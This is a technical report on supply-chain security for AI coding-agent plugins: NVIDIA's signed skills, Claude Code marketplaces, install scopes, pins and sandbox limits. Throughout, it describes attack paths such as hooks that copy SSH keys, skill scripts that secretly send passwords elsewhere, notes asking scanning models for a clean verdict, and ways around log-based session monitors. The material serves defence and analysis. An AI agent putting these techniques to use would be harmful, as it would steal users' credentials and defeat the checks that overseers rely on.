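# Signature verification and permission scoping for AI coding-agent plugins: what current platforms implement

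## What coding-agent plugins contain and what can be checked about them

AI coding agents are programs that let a language model read files, edit them and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Developers can extend these agents with packages written by other people, which usually run with the same access to the machine as the person who installed them. Signature verification and related checks show whether a package is what its publisher released. Permission scoping limits what the package may do once it runs.

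*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the core package format to October 2025, when Anthropic introduced it, and reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Attackers have also used the format. In July 2026, one campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens before it was disrupted. The paper also cites a January 2026 scan of 42,447 packages, which found at least one security vulnerability, whether careless or malicious, in 26.1% of them.

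### The parts of a plugin

Suppose a developer writes a plugin called "deploy", which releases a web project to a server. In Claude Code's layout its folder could look like this:

```
deploy/
  .claude-plugin/plugin.json         name and description
  skills/deploy/SKILL.md             instructions for the model
  skills/deploy/scripts/release.sh   script that uploads the site
  hooks/hooks.json                   one hook
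  .mcp.json                          one MCP server
```

A plugin is a package that bundles skills with other components, and the client is the agent program that installs and runs the plugin. A skill is a folder containing a file called `SKILL.md`. The file starts with a short header that gives a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, such as "run the tests, then run release.sh with the name of the target server".

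A hook is an action that the client runs automatically at a set event. The hook in deploy runs `git fetch` whenever a session starts, to update the local copy of the project's history. An MCP server is a program or remote service that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The server in deploy offers a tool that reports whether the site is up. Its entry in `.mcp.json` is a single command, `npx @example/deploy-server`. npx is part of npm, the main JavaScript package manager. It runs the named package, downloading it first if the machine lacks it, so the folder doesn't contain the server's own code.

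The remaining file, `plugin.json`, is the manifest. Claude Code does not require it, and the only required field is the name. According to Anthropic, Claude Code strips any top-level field it does not recognise and still loads the plugin, so if an author invented a field listing deploy's limits, Claude Code would not enforce them.

### From publication to use

The author publishes the deploy plugin by pushing its folder to a git repository, and a marketplace then lists it. Neither step runs anything on a user's machine. A Claude Code marketplace is a file that tells the client which plugins exist and where to fetch each one. Anthropic calls it "a catalog, not a hosted store". Anyone can host one from a git repository or a URL, according to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*. Different people may therefore control the marketplace, the repository and the npm package behind the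 server.

A user who types the install command inside a session first sees a details pane, which can list the skills, hooks and servers that the plugin will add. Anthropic notes that for plugins from a local or custom marketplace, the pane may show only that Claude Code will discover the components during installation. The user then picks an install scope, which determines the users and projects the plugin is enabled for but doesn't change what the plugin can do. Claude Code then installs the plugin's folder, along with any other plugins it declares as dependencies.

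After that, each component gets its chance to act at a different moment.

| Component | When it first has an effect | Tool-permission check beforehand |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Skill's name and description | Every turn, once the plugin has loaded | None; it is text in the model's context |
| MCP server | When the client starts it, with the plugin enabled | None for starting the process; calls to its tools do go through the check |
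| Hook | At the next session start | None |
| Body of `SKILL.md` | When the model judges it relevant, or the user invokes it | It is text, and acts only through the agent's tools |
| `release.sh` | When the model follows the instructions | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers the command |

The hook and the server deserve the most attention because they can both start before the user types a first request, with the user's access to files, keys and the network. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* says that plugin servers start automatically once the plugin is enabled, and Anthropic's *Hooks reference* warns that command hooks run with "your full user permissions". If an attacker replaced the hook's `git fetch` with a command that copies the user's SSH keys, that command would run without any action by the model.

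The skill is weaker at first, because text alone can't run anything. But its description is in the model's context on every turn, even if the user never deploys anything, so its author always has a chance to influence the model. When the user asks for a release, the model loads the full instructions and runs the script. Li and colleagues point out that only the script's output enters the model's context, not its source. If `release.sh` uploads the site, sends a copy of the project's passwords elsewhere and prints "Release complete", the model's context shows only a successful release.

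Li and colleagues define *A* as the set of all actions open to the agent (file operations, network calls, starting other programs) and *D* as the part of *A* that a skill declares in its description and header. At installation the user approves *D*, plus whatever else they happened to read, but the skill receives all of *A*. They call the actions in *A* but outside *D*, written *A* \ *D*, the consent gap. For deploy, *D* is roughly "test the project and upload it", and *A* \ *D* includes reading every private key in the home directory. The gap persists because the approval attaches to the skill's identity and so carries over to later sessions and to later, altered versions.

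Red Hat (2026) describes a similar chain for whole plugins, in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script reaches an MCP server, though the user consented only to the install. A client can partly address this by asking again before particular commands, as Claude Code does, but hooks and the server process run without that prompt.

### Five checks and what each leaves open

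Someone could inspect deploy before any of this happens. Platforms have five main ways of doing so.

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a 256-bit digest, and changing one letter of `release.sh` produces a completely different one. To cover a folder, a publisher can list the digest of each file. The client can recompute the digests to check whether it received the same bytes that were used to make the list, but this doesn't show who made the list. An attacker who can replace the script on a download server can often replace the list too.

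Digital signatures address that weakness with a pair of keys. The publisher uses a private key to produce a signature from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the digest. NVIDIA ships signatures with its own skills. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these bytes, but the bytes may still be harmful, since a malicious publisher can sign them too. The client also needs a reliable way to identify the key's owner, because a valid signature alone doesn't establish who signed.

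Provenance is a record of where a package came from and how it was built or published. For deploy's server, the record might name the source repository, the exact revision and the build service that produced the npm package. Users can check it to confirm that the package came from that repository, which matters because what an author uploads to npm can differer from the source on display. Provenance doesn't establish that whoever controlled the repository was honest, since someone who steals the maintainer's login can publish a malicious release with an accurate record. It adds less for the skill, because the client usually fetches the skill's files directly from the repository without a build step.

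A commit pin identifies the exact revision of the repository that the catalogue's keeper meant. Git computes a revision's identifier from its contents and history, so the pin works much like a digest. Without a pin, a catalogue entry may point to a branch, and "deploy" then refers to whatever the author pushed most recently. A pin does not show that anyone read the revision, and it can also keep a catalogue entry fixed to a malicious one.

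Only a malware scan examines what the package would do. A program, often another language model, reads the files and searches for signs of theft, sabotage or hidden instructions. A clean result means that this scanner, on that day, recognised nothing bad in the part it read, which does not establish that the package is safe. Attackers can place a payload beyond the length that the scanner reads, reword phrases that would trigger it, or include a note asking the scanning model for a clean verdict. They can also split the harm between a plain-looking dependency and written instructions telling the agent how to use it, so that a scanner reading only code and a scanner reading only text both pass the package.

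The word "verified" on a plugin's listing can refer to any of three properties: integrity, identity or safety. Integrity means that nobody has altered the files, and digests, pins and signatures help protect it. Identity means who is responsible for the files, and signatures and provenance give evidence about it. Safety depends on what the files do when they run. A release of deploy could arrive unaltered from a known and honest author and still wipe the production server because of a bug. Of the five checks, only the scan gives direct evidence about safety, and it is the easiest to fool.

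### Contents outside the folder

A check on deploy's folder also misses the external packages that deploy uses. The `npx` line specifies a package on the npm registry without a version, and that package has its own dependencies. Suppose the next release adds instructions in `SKILL.md` for the agent to install a command-line tool with Homebrew and a Python library with pip, and `release.sh` builds a helper with Cargo, Rust's package manager. The skill and its companion server would then use four package managers. Each resolves names by its own rules, and some run code from a package during installation, before anyone has called it. If a client disables npm's install scripts, pip may still run a package's build code.

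The plugin's contents are thus the folder plus whatever those four registries return on a given day. A digest or a commit pin fixes only the folder. The outside packages can change while the folder stays the same, and a valid signature over the folder remains valid. Exact versions and recorded digests for every outside package would close much of this gap, but they would need to be maintained across several ecosystems with different lockfile formats.

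Skills that install packages are exposed to attacks that package registries have faced for a decade. An attacker can register a name one letter away from a popular package's, or take over a name that its first owner gave up. An attacker can also publish a public package under the name of a company's private one, with a higher version number, so that machines install the public one instead. In a newer variant, attackers register package names that language models tend to invent, then wait for a model-written script to request one. A marketplace's scanner may check only the line that names the package, not the package's contents.

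Two further kinds of attack have no close counterpart in older registries. Some clients let the agent search for skills and install them, and the agent chooses largely by reading descriptions. Li and colleagues observe that the attacker writes those descriptions. A skill can also tell the agent to fetch instructions from a web page, and whoever controls that page can change the agent's behaviour after every check has finished. The client is also a package with dependencies, and a compromise there could undermine all the other defences.

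### Three kinds of limit

No check of a package's contents can determine how it will behave, so platforms also restrict what it can do. These restrictions apply to different things.

Session permissions apply to the agent as a whole. A rule in Claude Code names a tool and often a pattern, so `Bash(npm run *)` covers any shell command that begins with `npm run`. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the client checks these rules before any tool runs. Anthropic also says that a command matching no rule needs the user's approval by default. A package permission would apply only to deploy, for example by letting it contact one server and read one folder, whatever the rest of the session is allowed to do. The skill format has an `allowed-tools` field that looks like such a limit, but Li and colleagues note that the specification does not require clients to enforce it.

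A sandbox restricts running processes. The operating system or a container blocks their access to files and network addresses outside a set boundary, even if the client and the model have both been deceived. It restricts only the processes inside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while command hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Switching it on would therefore confine `release.sh` when the agent runs it in the ordinary way, but not the deploy plugin's hook or server. To confine those too, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program. Even then, deploy, every other plugin and the user's own work in the session share one boundary, and any of them can leak what the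 agent can read to any address the boundary allows.

Session permissions also don't distinguish commands the user requested from commands that come from a skill's instructions. Suppose that on Monday a user debugging a web service allows `Bash(curl *)` so that the agent can send test requests without asking each time. On Tuesday, the deploy skill's instructions tell the agent to send the project's password file to an outside address with curl. The command matches the rule, so the client runs it. The user's words and the skill's words are one stretch of text in the model's context, and the command carries no label showing which of them led to it. The operating system can't distinguish them either, because both commands run under the same user account. If the user removes the rule, the client will ask again before harmless test requests too.

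MCP tools are a partial exception. In Claude Code, an MCP tool's full name includes its plugin and server, so a user-written hook can recognise and block calls to the deploy plugin's server. The hook only covers the agent's calls to the server, which is a separate process and can open files without a tool call.

### Four questions for each mechanism

Platforms combine these checks and limits in different ways, and four questions make them comparable.

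1. What is checked? A signature over `SKILL.md` alone and a signature over every file in the folder are different protections under the same name, and neither reaches the npm package.
2. Who checks it? The marketplace, the client on the user's machine and the user can each do the work. A check on the marketplace's server does nothing for someone who installs straight from a git address.
3. When does the check happen? A scan at publication cannot cover an update that arrives a month later, nor a package that npx downloads when the session starts.
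4. What happens on failure? Anthropic's scan of uploaded skills and plugins has three outcomes: a pass installs normally, a warning leaves the package usable once the user acknowledges a banner, and a fail blocks it by default, according to Anthropic. Claude Code's shell sandbox has a more forgiving default. If it cannot start, because a component is missing or the platform does not support it, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless someone has changed a setting to make the client exit.

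## NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA publishes skills that teach coding agents to use its software, such as the cuOpt optimisation library. It lists 110 of them in a public GitHub catalogue, each with a digital signature that anyone can check. The company still describes the signing as a public experiment.

The signature is a separate file, `skill.oms.sig`, at the top of the skill's folder. It uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that the Open Source Security Foundation announced in June 2025 for machine-learning models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model is usually a set of files that have to match, such as weights, settings and a tokenizer, and that one OMS signature covers the whole set. A skill has a similar structure. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine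 this month's `SKILL.md` with an older `release.sh` that has a known bug, and both signatures would be valid.

### From files to signature

Suppose NVIDIA adopted the skill inside the deploy plugin and signed its folder, `skills/deploy/`. The reference tool for the format is model-signing, a Python package from the open-source project Sigstore. It first computes a digest of every file, using SHA-256 by default, and lists the digests beside the file paths:

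```
SKILL.md              3f8a51...
scripts/release.sh    b01c9e...
```

The signer then signs this list with a private key. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool stores the list, the signature and whatever a verifier needs to check them in one JSON file. NVIDIA signs with certificates. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that with this method, the file includes the signer's certificate chain. A certificate links a public key to a name and is signed by the party vouching for that link.

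The tool first checks that the signature matches the list of digests, then recomputes the digests from the folder on disk and compares them with the list. If an attacker edits `release.sh`, the comparison fails. If the attacker also updates the digest in the list to match, the signature check fails.

The attacker could still sign the corrected list with a new key and enclose their own certificate made out in NVIDIA's name. To prevent this, the user gives the tool NVIDIA's root certificate, `nv-agent-root-cert.pem`, and the tool accepts only signers whose certificate chain leads back to it. The download address in NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* points to the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. An intruder who controlled that repository could therefore replace the skills, the signatures and the root certificate together, and a new user's check would succeed. The certificate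 better protects users who saved it before the intrusion or got the skill from another site.

The list leaves out the signature file. By default it also leaves out `.git/`, `.github/`, `.gitattributes` and `.gitignore`, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. The tool stops with an error on symbolic links, which can point outside the folder, unless the signer allows them. Signers can also exclude other paths. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded these exclusions and the tool skips the same paths when it verifies, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. A successful verification therefore covers only what the signer chose to include. NVIDIA says its signatures cover every file and subdirectory.

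*Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed excluding signature and attestation files by default, so that others could later add statements about a model without breaking its signature. As of April 2026, Sigstore's maintainers had put the change on hold.

### Checking the deploy skill

After installing the tool with `pip install model-signing`, a user would check deploy like this:

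```
model_signing verify certificate skills/deploy \
  --signature skills/deploy/skill.oms.sig \
  --certificate-chain nv-agent-root-cert.pem
```

In this form, the check is strict and fails if the folder contains a file that isn't on the signed list. The `--ignore-unsigned-files` option makes the tool ignore such files. This can be useful because running a skill may leave caches or output in its folder, but *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends the strict form for production unless there is a documented reason to allow additions. The sample commands in the catalogue's README and in NVIDIA's blog post about the scheme both include the option, so anyone who copies them gets the weaker check.

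The table shows how the two forms treat five changes to deploy after NVIDIA has signed it.

| Change | Strict check | With `--ignore-unsigned-files` |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One byte of `release.sh` | Fails | Fails |
| A new file in `scripts/` | Fails | Passes |
| A new file in `.github/` | Passes | Passes |
| A different command in the plugin's hook | Passes | Passes |
| Different code at an address that `release.sh` downloads from | Passes | Passes |

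Signatures handle the case in the first row best. Deleting a file has the same effect as editing one. When Red Hat signed a language model, deleted its `config.json` and reran the check, the result was "Signature mismatch".

An added file can run even if nothing in the signed files refers to it. Suppose deploy also had a Python script that imports the standard `json` module. Python searches the script's own folder first, so a new file there called `json.py` would run in place of the standard module, with every signed file unchanged. The strict check would stop this attack, but the command in the README would let it through.

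NVIDIA's signature does not cover the plugin's hooks because it covers only the skill's folder, where the signature itself is stored. `hooks/hooks.json` and `.mcp.json`, which can start programs before the first request, are elsewhere in the plugin. The OMS format does not prevent a publisher from signing the whole plugin folder, but that signature would be different from the one NVIDIA ships with each skill.

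The last row shows the same gap as outside packages. The script `release.sh` downloads an upload helper, but the signature covers only the helper's address, not its contents. An author can narrow the gap by writing the helper's expected digest into `release.sh` and having the script reject any download that doesn't match. The digest is then part of a signed file, so an attacker can't change it unnoticed. This works only for downloads that are meant to stay the same, and the author has to sign a new release for every new version of the helper.

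### Who runs the check

NVIDIA tells users to install its skills with `npx skills add nvidia/skills`, which runs an installer from the software company Vercel. The installation instructions contain no verification step, though the verification command above appears further down the page as an option. NVIDIA's documentation names no coding agent that checks `skill.oms.sig` when it installs or loads a skill, and NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* assigns the check to "consumers or CI", meaning users or the automated systems that build and test their code. Agent Plugins 1.0, the shared package format, has no signature field, so it gives clients no common place to look for a signature.

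So the user must run the strict check, and probably few individuals will. An organisation can do this more easily by having one build job run the check and copy only the skills that pass into an internal repository.

NVIDIA advises users to verify the final installed folder. An installed skill becomes available the next time the agent loads its skills, so users should run the check before starting a new session. The check doesn't protect against later edits, including the agent's own, unless someone repeats it.

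Version 1.0 of the command-line tool had a bug. After a failed verification, it could also print that verification had passed and exit with a success code. A build job that checked only the exit code would have accepted an altered folder. Sigstore fixed the bug in version 1.0.1.

### The other parts of "verified"

NVIDIA now requires a signature, a catalogue entry, a security scan, an evaluation and a skill card before it calls a skill verified.

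Each catalogue entry shows which product team owns the skill. Teams keep their skills in their own repositories, and an automated job copies them to the public catalogue every day. The job drops any skill that lacks a signature file, a skill card or a set of evaluation tasks.

The scanner, SkillSpector, looks for ordinary software risks such as vulnerable dependencies, access to credentials and code that sends data out. It also looks for risks particular to agents, including hidden instructions and scripts whose behavior doesn't match the skill's description. A reviewer can accept a finding if the reason is recorded. NVIDIA's pages give conflicting accounts of what the scanner covers. The signing page tells publishers to run it on the complete folder, but *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* says it covers a staged subset that excludes the artifact and evaluation folders. If the second account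 is right, the signature covers more than the scan, and an unscanned script in the evaluation folder could carry a valid NVIDIA signature. Even a full scan could miss some attacks, since *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, found that detectors fail on attacks that combine code with written instructions.

In the evaluation, agents attempt the same tasks in a sandbox with and without the skill, and the difference is recorded in `BENCHMARK.md`. This mostly measures whether the skill is useful, not whether someone has tampered with it, though security is one of the scored dimensions.

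The skill card, `skill-card.md`, records a skill's function, owner, licence, dependencies and known risks. In NVIDIA's example, a developer uses the card to find out what the cuOpt routing skill accesses besides the cuOpt solver. The card does not limit what the skill can do. Publishers complete the card before signing, so a valid signature shows that its claims are the ones NVIDIA released.

### Stolen keys and old releases

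NVIDIA's signature check accepts an outdated release if its files are unchanged since signing. Suppose NVIDIA signs deploy 1.0 in March, finds a dangerous bug in `release.sh`, and signs a corrected version in April. If a careless mirror operator or an attacker offers the March folder with its March signature in May, the check still passes. NVIDIA's release checklist includes a step for publishers to make the version or signing identifier on the skill card match the release, but this helps only users who already know the current version. NVIDIA's signing instructions include no procedure for rejecting an old release or for revoking a certificate after someone steals the key.

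OMS supports signing through Sigstore, which would make the theft of a signing key easier to contain. Sigstore issues the signer a short-lived certificate tied to an account such as a GitHub login, and records each signing event in a public log that nobody can rewrite. A publisher that watches the log can notice a signature it didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default. NVIDIA chose conventional certificates, which OMS also permits and which suit a company that already manages its own keys, but they come without the log. If NVIDIA had to change its root certificate, users would need to find out and replace the file themselves.

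Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes giving each signed skill a version number that can only rise, and having the client reject any version lower than one it has already seen. In the example, this protects a user who installed the April release but not someone new in May, whose client has no earlier version to compare against. Metere lists revocation as an open problem, in particular how to stop a skill that is already running when its signer loses trust.

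### Apache Magpie's signed release

Apache Magpie is a collection of 70 skills for running open-source projects, including tasks such as holding release votes and triaging security reports. Under the Apache Software Foundation's rules, its official release is a signed source package on Apache's download server. The project also offers its skills through agent marketplaces, and describes those entries as a convenience layer derived from the release's git tag. A tag is a readable label for one revision of a repository, and someone with write access can move it to a different revision.

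The default command for adding the marketplace in Claude Code, `/plugin marketplace add apache/magpie`, follows the main development branch rather than the release tag. To stay on a release, the user has to append a version such as `@0.2.0`. Either way, Claude Code clones the repository from GitHub, so the signature on the source package isn't used. The plugin includes a hook that runs a script at the start of each session. According to Magpie, the script only compares version numbers and makes no network calls, but marketplace users have no signature to confirm that their copy matches the released script.

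Unlike NVIDIA's signature, Apache's covers the hooks and manifests as well as the skills, because Apache signs the source package. But Apache's signature stays on the download server. NVIDIA's is stored in the skill's folder, so anyone can check an installed copy wherever it came from. To check a marketplace copy of Magpie, a user would have to download the source package, verify it and compare the two sets of files. Magpie recommends the marketplaces for a quick trial and its own setup command for real adoption. The command can install from the signed release, records a pin in the user's project and detects later drift from that pin.

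### What a valid signature justifies

NVIDIA writes that signing "does not prove a skill is safe". Metere goes further, arguing that until someone has verified a skill's behaviour, a client should treat it as untrusted code even if it is signed, and must ask a human before every action the client can't undo. Metere also asserts, without measuring it, that people who face that many prompts start approving all of them, so approval becomes a formality. A separate check of the skill's behaviour would let the client ask less often.

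Metere's scheme gives each skill a list of declared capabilities and one of four levels. For the deploy skill, the capabilities might be reading the project folder, running `release.sh` and contacting one server.

| Level | Basis | When the client asks a human |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Unverified | A valid signature at most | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its capabilities | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
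| Tested | The skill has also passed a test among agents that try to do damage | As for declared, with checks of the log during the session |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof, which the paper calls aspirational | As for tested |

(The paper is inconsistent about actions outside the list. One passage has the client deny them outright.)

NVIDIA's process is close to the second level, because a reviewer has looked at the skill and a signer vouches for the result. In Metere's scheme, an organisation could authorise NVIDIA's key to declare skills. It would also need a list of capabilities that the client can enforce, because a skill card is only a description.

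The third level depends on comparing what changed with what the client recorded. Let *D* be the changes that occurred in a watched set of files, and *S* the irreversible actions that the client's log records as approved and successfully carried out. The session passes if *D* and *S* contain the same pairs of operation and target, the same number of times. For example, if the log records one approved write, to `index.html`, but `admin.html` also changed, *D* has an entry that *S* lacks and the session fails. The session also fails if the log records a deletion that never took place.

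Metere ran 27,000 simulated sessions and inserted a fault into 21,600 of them, such as a write that bypassed the approval step or a false log entry. The comparison caught every fault and raised no alarm in the 5,400 clean sessions. It catches the four kinds of fault used by definition, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In a second experiment, language models from ten families wrote 4,816 adversarial requests, and Metere's open-source client blocked 76.3% of them with no false alarms. Metere attributes the misses to botched requests that gave the client nothing to block. Both experiments tested the client's controls, without taking an actual skill from unverified to tested.

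The comparison also doesn't detect data theft. If `release.sh` uploads the site and secretly sends the project's passwords to a stranger, no watched file changes, so the session can pass. Metere acknowledges this gap and a related one, in which the skill writes harmful content to a file the user approved.

Other methods also have gaps. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool that analyses a skill's files before it runs to check whether it could exceed its declared capabilities. On a benchmark of 540 skills, half of them malicious, the tool raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 96.15%, so it missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills.

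Metere is right that a signature alone shouldn't exempt a skill from approval prompts. Signing is still necessary, though, because a check of a skill's behaviour applies only to the exact bytes that were checked. If someone reviews the deploy skill and the user's copy differs by one line, the user can't rely on that review. Metere's loader rejects any skill whose signature doesn't verify, and it ties each test result to the digest of the version that passed.

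A signature also lets users check who published a skill without relying on a site's badge. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that anyone can describe a skill as "verified" or "official", and that enforcement depends on the marketplace. NVIDIA distributes skills through several sites, including GitHub and Hugging Face, and users can check a copy from any of them against the same root certificate. If a signed release later turns out to be harmful, an organisation can use the release's list of digests to search its machines for those exact files.

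## Claude Code's plugin marketplaces

Claude Code doesn't check a publisher's signature when it installs a plugin. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* defines seven source types for marketplace entries, none of which has a signature field. Users instead depend on the marketplace's maintainer to review plugins before listing them and to pin each entry to an exact version. In an August 2026 article, Red Hat called this an implicit trust model, with no central vetting, code signing, version pinning or sandboxing. Some of these points apply to every marketplace, but others are wrong about Anthropic's own.

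### The deploy plugin in three marketplaces

Suppose first that deploy is in Anthropic's official marketplace. Claude Code registers this marketplace automatically the first time someone opens an interactive session, so the user only needs to run `/plugin install deploy@claude-plugins-official`. Anthropic includes plugins at its discretion, but it didn't write all of them. The repository has separate folders for Anthropic's plugins and third-party ones. In the repository's README, *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, Anthropic warns that it cannot verify that plugins will work as intended or that they "won't change".

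The community marketplace holds third-party plugins, and users have to add it themselves. Anthropic reviews and scans each submission before listing it, then pins the entry to the commit that passed. If deploy's author pushes a malicious commit the next day, new users still get the scanned one. The author can't move the pin by editing the catalogue either, because Anthropic closes outside pull requests and makes all changes through its internal review process. The pin only works if the client enforces it, and Plugin4Shell, covered in the next section, is a failure of that check.

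If a company called Acme instead lists the deploy plugin in its own marketplace, Anthropic reviews nothing, and Acme decides whether to pin the entry.

| | Official | Community | Any other |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Who adds it | Claude Code | The user | Usually the user |
| Review by Anthropic | Curated list | Automated validation and safety screening | None |
| Commit pin | No general promise | Every plugin | Owner's choice |
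| Marketplace name | Reserved | Reserved | Not reserved |
| Automatic updates by default | On | Off | Off, with exceptions |

Anthropic's web directory gives some plugins an "Anthropic Verified" badge. According to Anthropic, every submission goes through a basic automated review, and plugins with the badge have had an additional review for quality and safety. That description includes no criteria for the additional review and no commitment to repeat it for new releases. Anthropic also cautions that there are limits to what it can review. The badge is a reason to prefer one listing over another, but users can't check the installed files against it, as they can with NVIDIA's signature.

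### Protected names

Claude Code reserves 16 marketplace names for Anthropic, including `claude-plugins-official`, `claude-community` and `healthcare`, and blocks imitations such as `official-claude-plugins`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code repeats the check every time it loads a marketplace, so a third-party marketplace that took a name before Anthropic reserved it stops loading. Anthropic also notes that the validation command accepts the exact official names, and that Claude Code rejects them only when someone tries to add the marketplace.

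Plugin names get weaker protection. The validator reports an error if a plugin's name passes as one of Anthropic's own, but Anthropic says Claude Code still installs and loads the plugin, so an attacker can skip the validator.

Other publishers get no reserved names. A user can register only one marketplace under each name, and adding a second replaces the first. If Acme's staff install from a marketplace called `acme-tools`, an attacker could persuade one of them to add another marketplace with the same name. On that person's machine, `deploy@acme-tools` would then refer to the attacker's plugin.

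### What the user sees before installing

Inside a session, the install command opens a details pane and waits. According to Anthropic, the pane's "Will install" section lists the commands, agents, skills, hooks, MCP servers and language servers that the plugin adds. An agent here is a set of instructions for a helper that the main model can give tasks to, and a language server gives the model code navigation and error reports. For plugins in the official marketplace, the pane also shows when the plugin was last updated and an estimate of how much text it adds to the model's context.

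The list shows that deploy has a hook, but perhaps not what the hook does. `claude plugin details` prints a similar inventory after installation, and in Anthropic's sample output the entry for a hook gives only the event that triggers it, `SessionStart`. A hook that runs `git fetch` and one that copies SSH keys would look identical there. Anthropic's description of "Will install" also leaves out monitors, shell commands that a plugin can keep running in the background for a whole session.

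For a local or custom marketplace, the pane may not list the components, probably because Claude Code doesn't fetch a remote plugin's files until it installs the plugin. Someone installing the deploy plugin from Acme may therefore have to agree before learning whether it contains a hook. They could read Acme's repository first, but without a pin the files might change before the install.

To go ahead, the user picks one of three install scopes.

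| Install scope | Where the plugin is enabled | Settings file |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User | Every project on this machine, for this user | `~/.claude/settings.json` |
| Project | This repository, for everyone who works in it | `.claude/settings.json` |
| Local | This repository, for this user | `.claude/settings.local.json` |

The installation scope doesn't restrict what the plugin can do. If the user installs the deploy plugin at local scope in one website's repository, its hook can read every private key in the home directory whenever a session starts there. A narrower scope only reduces the number of sessions in which this could happen.

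Project scope affects collaborators because the settings file is part of the repository. Committing that file enables the deploy plugin for them, but Anthropic says each collaborator must still run an install command once per clone to get its files. A repository can also register a marketplace for collaborators, which Claude Code adds without a separate prompt once they trust the project folder.

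### The session and the shell

The shell command, `claude plugin install`, installs the plugin at user scope unless the user specifies another, and it doesn't open the details pane. On Anthropic's website, the Claude Code button on a plugin's listing copies this command. Someone who finds the deploy plugin there and pastes the command into a terminal never sees the "Will install" list.

The difference matters more when the marketplace is also new to the user. Both forms accept a `--marketplace` option, which adds a marketplace and installs a plugin from it in one step:

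```
claude plugin install deploy --marketplace acme/plugins
```

In a session, the equivalent command shows the source that Claude Code resolved, asks the user to confirm it, and then opens the details pane. The shell version adds the marketplace without confirmation and installs the plugin. A user who copies that command from a web page and runs it accepts both Acme's catalogue and deploy's hook, which can run the next time Claude Code starts.

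Both routes do require acceptance for one unusual kind of plugin, where the marketplace entry names a shell command that produces the plugin's folder. For example, a code editor might generate the plugin to match the user's setup. Claude Code displays the exact command and waits for the user to accept it. A script can accept with `--yes`, or with the digest of a command that an earlier run displayed. The digest works only if the command, the plugin and the marketplace catalogue are unchanged. According to Anthropic, neither option works inside a Claude Code session, so the agent can't use them to accept a command on the user's behalf.

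Users can also get plugins without running either install command. Each time a signed-in user starts Claude Code in a terminal, it now syncs plugins in the background, including those the user has turned on for their claude.ai account and those their organisation has turned on for its members. The user can turn off a synced plugin unless the organisation requires it.

### Digests and pins

Whether an entry fixes the plugin's contents depends on the type of source, and for most types on the marketplace owner too.

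| Source | What the entry can fix | If the owner omits it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Git repository | A full commit identifier | The latest commit on the default branch, or on the branch or tag named |
| Zip file | A SHA-256 digest of the file | Whatever the address returns |
| npm package | A version, but no digest | Whichever version npm selects |
| Folder in the marketplace's repository | Nothing separately | The copy that comes with the marketplace |
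| Local command | The text of the command, but not the folder it produces | Not applicable, since the command is required |

When a catalogue lists a digest for a zip file, Claude Code checks every download against it and refuses to install a file that doesn't match. This would stop an attacker who broke into Acme's download server and replaced the file, but not one who could edit Acme's catalogue, because that attacker could change the digest as well.

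An npm entry can name an exact version, but it relies on the registry to return the same files every time. When Claude Code fetches a plugin from npm, it runs `npm install` with the package's install scripts enabled, so a malicious release could run code before the plugin loads.

Claude Code treats a plugin's own JavaScript dependencies more strictly. If the plugin's folder contains a `package.json` and a supported lockfile, which records exact versions, the client installs those versions and blocks their install scripts. Deploy's author could close part of the gap described earlier by putting the server's code in the plugin's folder and locking its dependencies, instead of starting the server with `npx @example/deploy-server`, which names no version. A commit pin would then cover the server's code and the list of versions it needs.

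A marketplace's owner can replace its plugin pins at any time, because users can follow the marketplace at a branch or tag but not at a fixed commit. The owner can also change a plugin's behaviour without touching its repository. By default, a marketplace entry may add components to a plugin, and Anthropic says any hooks the entry defines for an event replace the plugin's own hooks for that event. For example, Acme could pin deploy to a harmless commit and still use the catalogue to replace `git fetch` with another command.

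Command sources have the loosest checks of any source type. The user accepts the text of a command, and Claude Code reruns that command in the background once per session. If the resulting folder has changed, Claude Code normally installs it as a new version, reloads it in the running session, and notifies the user. The user has to accept again only if the marketplace owner changes the command or its mode.

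### Updates

Automatic updates are on by default for the official marketplace, most of Anthropic's other marketplaces, and any marketplace users add from claude.ai. They are off by default for the community marketplace and ordinary third-party marketplaces. Anthropic lists two of its own marketplaces, `knowledge-work-plugins` and `first-party-plugins`, as exceptions that also start with updates off.

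After a session starts, Claude Code refreshes the marketplaces that have automatic updates on and replaces the plugin copies on disk. The current session keeps using the old version until the next session loads the new one. Claude Code notifies the user that the plugin has changed, but Anthropic doesn't describe asking the user to review the details pane again. If an update to the deploy plugin in the official marketplace added a hook, the hook would run at the next session start under the consent the user gave to the earlier version.

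Automatic updates give users of the official marketplace security fixes without any effort, but would deliver a compromised release just as easily. Users of the community marketplace keep the version they installed, even if it has a known flaw, until they update it or turn on automatic updates.

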